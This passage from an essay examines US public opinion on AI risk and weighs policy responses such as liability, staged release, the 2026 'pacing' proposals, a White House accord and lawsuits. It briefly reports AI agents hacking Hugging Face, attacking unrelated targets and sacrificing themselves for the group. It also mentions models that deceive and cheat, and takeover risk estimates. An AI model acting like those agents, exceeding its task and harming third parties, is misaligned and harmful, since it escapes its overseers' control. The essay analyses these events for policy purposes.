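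Some evidence also suggests a more general attitude. CBS News (2026) found in March that people who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for military analysis. Those tasks have little in common except AI, so some people may just be warier of it than others in any use. That would not explain why the same public welcomes AI in medical research and fears it in the courts.

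### Do people respond to events?

The biggest change in the Pew figures came between 2022 and 2023, when the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent. ChatGPT had been available for only about two weeks at the time of the 2022 survey, and it became widely known in the months that followed. Either bias or sound judgement could explain the rise, because ChatGPT was new and also showed people that AI could do far more than most had realised. If people had been reacting only to its novelty, their concern should have faded as they got used to it. It did fade among people aged 50 to 64, but not in the population as a whole.

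Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The share who felt they knew something about AI rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 70 per cent in 2026, so the latest rise in negative opinion came as AI was becoming more familiar.

Gallup also found that people had noticed AI getting better. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought it drove a car worse than a person fell by seven points, and the shares who thought it gave worse financial and medical advice fell by six and five. People with a stubborn prejudice against machines might have refused to admit this improvement. Noticing it could reasonably make people more worried, since a more capable system can take more jobs and do more damage. In March, 51 per cent of Americans told the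 Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8 per cent said slower. People who had planned for slower change have some reason to call the pace too fast.

The Annenberg researchers questioned the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. If a general dislike of AI were driving both views, we would expect both figures to have risen.

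The polls clearly show that public opinion on AI changes, but they are much weaker evidence that it changes for good reasons. When data centres became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections, people may have learned something about noise and electricity bills, or they may have picked up a slogan.

### How the parties changed places

Noah Castelo and Adrian Ward reported in 2021 that conservatives were less comfortable with AI than liberals and trusted it less, apparently because they thought it riskier. At the time, this finding fitted the idea that people who resist change in general also resist AI.

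The pattern has since reversed. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans, while the national average had barely changed from 46 per cent. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks very serious.

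Castelo and Ward measured conservatism and asked different questions, so the comparison is not exact. Still, inherited temperament could hardly explain such a reversal in less than two years, and neither could evidence about AI, which was the same for everyone. The most likely explanation is that President Trump took office and backed rapid development, and voters followed or opposed him. A Democrat could defend her change of mind by saying that she trusts AI less when she distrusts the government that oversees it, but that would be a judgement about politics rather than the technology.

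Party loyalty has had less effect on what people want the government to do. Rutgers found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, and about half thought the same about promoting innovation. The shares were similar in both parties. People who disliked new technology as such would have no reason to want the government to promote it.

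### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic spent decades studying why people fear some hazards more than others. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new they were and whether people could avoid them. The ratings fell into two groups. The first, which Slovic called "dread", covers hazards that people cannot control or did not choose, that could cause a catastrophe, or whose risks fall unfairly. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science.

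The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths much more closely than the public's did. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Advanced AI probably scores high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Most people can't control it, did not choose it and don't understand it, so Slovic's work suggests they would be alarmed even if AI were fairly safe. That is a reason to doubt how well public worry reflects the danger. But novelty is only one part of unfamiliarity, which has a weaker influence than dread. Some of the qualities that arouse dread are also ones a careful person would consider. An economist who worries about irreversible change cares whether a harm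 could be catastrophic and whether anybody could stop it, and a citizen may reasonably object to a risk that other people chose for her.

People worry more about familiar dangers than strange ones. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the Annenberg surveys, people were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and jobs, which all worried people long before ChatGPT. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by Fortune, mentioned the film *The Terminator*, which may be a poor guide to AI. But his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job, and he knows that work first-hand.

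### The public and the experts

AI experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public. In Pew surveys published in 2025, 73 per cent of experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. About three-quarters of the experts and about a quarter of the public expected to benefit personally. If knowing more about AI makes people more hopeful, that counts against the public's judgement.

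The experts know more about AI, but they also chose to work on it, and many earn a good living from it. They may be right that they will benefit, and the public may also be right to expect less benefit. The two groups were closer on regulation, with more than half of each worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

Experts are less reassuring about the worst outcomes. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, led by Katja Grace, the median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something equally bad was 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more, depending on the question's wording, so wording affects specialists too. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

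That survey predates the most capable systems, and some specialists have since become more alarmed. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. One researcher's warning doesn't establish the risk, and others think he is badly wrong. But such alarm among specialists distinguishes AI from nuclear power, where Slovic found the public far more frightened than the specialists. A voter who worries about AI can find well-informed people who agree with her, including the heads of some AI companies who have called for a slower pace.

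### What happens when people learn more

Most people know little about how AI works. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and the average score was 48 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics. Their greater optimism therefore can't come from knowing more, at least as this test measures it. The public's caution evidently doesn't come from technical understanding either, but it may still be sensible, just as a patient who knows little anatomy may sensibly ask for a second opinion before an operation.

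A better test is to give people information and see whether their views change. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. Opinion therefore responds to what people read. However, a few headlines teach people little, and people might respond just as readily to false ones.

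The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) briefs people before asking their opinion. It tells them that some experts fear attacks on energy grids or AI systems that nobody can control, then sets out the views of experts who disagree. In a 2024 survey of this kind, large majorities of both parties supported government testing of some AI systems before release. Informed people can evidently be cautious, but this doesn't show whether the briefing changed anyone's mind.

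Discussion can also make people's caution more specific. In 2023 Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to learn about chatbots and discuss them in small groups. Afterwards, majorities accepted chatbots that seemed human or remembered earlier conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta, which makes chatbots, paid for the exercise, and chatbots are a much easier subject than superintelligence.

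Researchers could test caution about the pace of AI more directly by choosing two groups at random and giving only one of them the best arguments for going faster and for going slower. If far fewer people in that group than in the other said AI was moving "too fast", critics would have good evidence that the public's caution depends on not having heard the other side. If about as many did, critics would have to explain what was wrong with those people's reasons.

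## What each view implies for AI policy

Until researchers run such an experiment, governments must decide how to respond to a fear that may be mistaken. The economist Paul Portney described this predicament in *Trouble in Happyville* (1992). All 1,000 adults in an imaginary town believe that a natural substance in their drinking water causes cancer, and each would pay $1,000 a year to remove it. The ten best risk assessors in the world find no sign that it is harmful, but the residents distrust officials and don't believe the finding. The town's environmental director must either ignore what everyone wants or spend a million dollars a year treating water that is almost certainly safe.

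### Should governments act on mistaken fears?

Sunstein would first try to correct the residents' mistake. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their factual errors, and that expert officials should compare the costs and benefits of a rule before adopting it. He thought this comparison could sometimes favour doing more, because it can reveal dangers that the public neglects. He also accepted that fear itself does harm. If people in Happyville lose sleep or move away, and no explanation calms them, treating the water might be worthwhile even if it prevents no cancer.

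Slovic doubted that experts can measure risk without making value judgements. In American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, for example, accidental deaths fell per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner, so an energy official could say that mining had become safer while a union leader could say it had become more dangerous. AI regulators will have to make similar choices about how to measure risk. If the rate of serious failures per use halves while people use AI four times as much, the total number of serious failures will double. Slovic also found that industry toxicologists thought chemicals were safer than university toxicologists did.

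The Yale law professor Dan Kahan reviewed Sunstein's book with Slovic and others. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), they argued that people's beliefs about danger depend on their idea of a good society. People who prize free markets tend to dismiss warnings about pollution, while people who distrust big business tend to believe them. Experts who treat such disagreements as mistakes about numbers may settle a political question without admitting that it is political.

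Sunstein replied that a false belief is not a good basis for law just because it expresses somebody's values. If a woman overestimates the danger of a reactor because she dislikes the company that runs it, officials should correct her estimate, and she can then argue openly against the company. This seems right. Kahan's own research also makes it harder to rely on the public's view of the facts. He and his colleagues found that Americans given balanced information about nanotechnology divided along cultural lines, while those not given the information did not. The political parties may have swapped positions on AI for a similar reason.

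But Sunstein's approach works best when experts broadly agree, as they do in Happyville. Suppose a rule costs 1 per cent as much as the disaster it would prevent. An official who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent should adopt the rule, and one who puts it at 0.1 per cent should reject it. AI specialists disagree by at least this much, so a government could largely determine the result by choosing whom to consult. Cost-benefit analysis would still help by showing which assumption matters most. Somebody would then have to decide how much risk people should bear, and technical expertise gives nobody special authority to make that decision.

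### From the arguments to policies

Someone who thinks caution about AI is an evolved bias will want a policy that works regardless of how frightened people are. Liability law is one such policy, because it makes companies pay for the harm they actually cause. Insurers would also have a reason to estimate the danger accurately, since they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. People running a moratorium don't have the same incentive to find out if the danger was exaggerated.

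As Wiener pointed out, liability deters too weakly against the very worst disasters. Hanson suggested a remedy in "Foom Liability" (2023), a blog post named after a slang word for AI that suddenly improves itself out of control. Companies would pay extra for small accidents that resemble the beginning of such a disaster. They would owe

(M + H) × Fᴺ,

where H is the harm done, M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose, with F greater than 1, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and theft. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 10. A company whose software did $1 million of harm would owe $2 million if there were no warning signs, and $20 billion if there were four. A law could also require companies to insure themselves, so that they couldn't escape the bill by going bankrupt.

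Hanson's remedy depends on small accidents happening before a large one. Courts would have nothing to punish if a system behaved well until it could take control.

People who want to keep options open would instead regulate each step according to how hard it is to undo. A company could first run a new model internally under close watch, then let a few outsiders test it, then sell access that it can withdraw. It would publish the weights last, if at all. Before each stage, the company or a regulator would say which test results would stop the process and which would allow it to continue. Staged release becomes a formality if there is no rule for stopping it. A pause also needs a rule for resuming, or it can go on for years after people have learned what they paused to learn. The scientists who paused genetic experiments before the Asilomar conference avoided this by meeting within months to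 decide what to do next.

Governments can also prepare to act before deciding how. In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic and other safety advocates had until then mostly asked for transparency laws, limits on chip exports and better data on jobs, partly to "preserve optionality". They could not tell what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. He now thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules.

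A follower of Cohen would ask for people's consent before AI replaces something they value. A town could vote on whether to keep human teachers, and a defendant could have the right to a human judge. Countries could reserve some areas of life for people, such as juries and the care of small children, while leaving companies free to use AI to discover drugs. Towns that kept human teachers might need help paying them. A local right to refuse AI would not protect anyone from a system that had escaped human control, so conservatives need rules for the most advanced systems too.

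The uncertain voters in Fernandez and Rodrik's model would need compensation that the winners could not later take back. Amodei proposes wage insurance for people who have to accept worse-paid jobs. If a worker's pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000, for example, the scheme might pay her half the difference for a few years. He also suggests tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. A later government could cancel income payments more easily than it could confiscate property. That favours another of his ideas, accounts that give everyone a share of the country's capital, especially if people receive them before most of the gains arrive.

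Money doesn't replace everything a job provides. Amodei thinks the need for meaning and purpose matters more than the need for income, but that policy can do little about it except give people time to adapt.

These policies are easier to reconcile than the arguments behind them. Almost all require companies to report serious accidents, because courts and regulators cannot respond to an accident that only the company knows about. Hanson and an AI safety researcher could both support outside testing, although he would expect reassuring results and she would expect alarming ones. They would disagree about whether to hold back a system that had not yet harmed anyone.

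### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Amodei (2026) made a proposal of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, the week that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI. He asked companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, which he called pacing. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so.

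Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, and some had sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They did little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

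Amodei saw little sense in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023. Models were so limited then that studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Now that models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two. This is a form of the argument from option value.

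His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators and give them offices, badges and laptops like employees'. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would admit them whether or not anyone else did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

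The third step was to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes what Amodei thought these might cover. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

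Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also supported slowing down. Altman said that AI would still improve rapidly, but more slowly than it could, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026)).

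Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed calls for an AI slowdown. He argued that market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He later said that companies worried about safety could pause on their own (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*). His position is close to what the bias view recommends. But customers mostly punish products that fail them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a company that had not asked them to do anything. Liability could discourage harm to third parties if the damages were large enough.

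President Trump objected that a slowdown might let China catch up. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, describe his remarks to reporters the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He accepted that there could be some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". Within days he had called the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. This mutual suspicion may be enough to prevent an agreement. European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

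Amodei replied to the objection about China that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little of America's advantage. His company also wanted the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. His argument is plausible for a small slowdown while the United States has a clear lead. It becomes weaker as the lead shrinks, or if only a long slowdown would make much difference to safety.

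### What followed

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei described the accord as only "a start".

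The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it or abandon its promises later. Outside evaluators can do little about a danger if nobody has agreed to act on their findings. The text allows for later laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. When President Xi visited that month, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it would help each government learn of dangers that the other had discovered.

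On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators. The law would also restrain AI self-improvement and pace the most advanced systems. Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he argued that liability is not enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points.

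The most specific proposal was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve later ones, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

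How much a wait slows AI development depends on its length. Suppose a company produces a better model every 90 days and makes no progress while it waits. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13 per cent. A 60-day wait slows it by 40 per cent, and a 90-day wait halves it, which would roughly cancel the recent doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic. In practice the effects would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Fourteen days may be long enough to find an obvious fault, but would hardly slow AI development.

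Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was still not satisfied in January. Unlike the accord, this delay had a stated purpose, a review date and a condition for extending it, so it is a fairly good example of the kind of delay that option value supports. However, Anthropic set its own standard and will decide for itself whether it has met that standard.

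Some critics think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations of models, waiting 14 days each time will delay this by only 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who should stop but only slows down a little. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do.

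Amodei thinks a halt would be "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would probably soon overtake it. Stopping would then achieve little directly, though it might persuade others that the danger was real. Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether stopping alone would be worth it. Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz has criticised his argument.

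### Sincere or self-serving?

Voters worried about AI can now cite the people who build it, but the companies may have other motives for wanting a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies also dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

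It is reasonable to suspect that AI companies' calls for caution serve their own interests. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help the leading companies stay ahead, and a rich company can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small one. Caution can also be good for business. Amodei writes that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Musk had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a major customer of his data centres.

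Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, points out that Meta is trying to catch up with its competitors. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, and its CEO, Jensen Huang, has said those companies should "run as fast as they can". If we ignored everyone with a financial interest, we would ignore most of the people who know the technology best.

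We can learn more from what the companies have given up. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but disclosing a risk to investors also protects a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic gave up little by including the warning. OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

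Anthropic's six-week delay is probably the best evidence of sincerity, since its rivals could use the time to catch up. Its shares were up about 8 per cent that morning, which suggests investors did not mind, although share prices can rise for many reasons. A company that cared only about appearances might also have delayed, but it would have had less reason to let METR's staff in to look for problems.

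The developers' stance supports only part of the public's caution. Amodei wants time to keep AI systems under control and prevent their misuse, but a driver who expects a self-driving truck to take his job gains nothing from better protection of model weights. Mowshowitz argues that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to race, even while it asks everyone to slow down.

### Governments and courts

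In June 2026, before the September essay, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the US government examine their best models for up to 30 days before release. This preserves options, because a company can still change its mind before it releases a model. The wait is short, and a president can revise the order at any time.

The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and let it restore them on 1 July. The withdrawal was temporary and left later decisions open. A Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about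 the framework. Unless officials publish their criteria, companies can't know what would trigger a withdrawal or end one, and voters can't tell whether the reason was safety or politics.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal reported that they were suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. If the nonprofits won, the halt need not be permanent, because a court can lift an order when circumstances change, but people would lose whatever they might have learned from building the models now. A judge in a consumer protection case is also poorly placed to decide when advanced AI has become safe enough, and the order would not bind companies in China. The plaintiffs also rely on the companies' own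 warnings about AI, which could lead executives to say less about the dangers they see.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, commits its signatories to much less. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web noted that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The promises prohibit nothing and are easy to revise. Shared alerts could also give governments the information they need to decide whether to slow down. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the promise to share alerts does not cover them.
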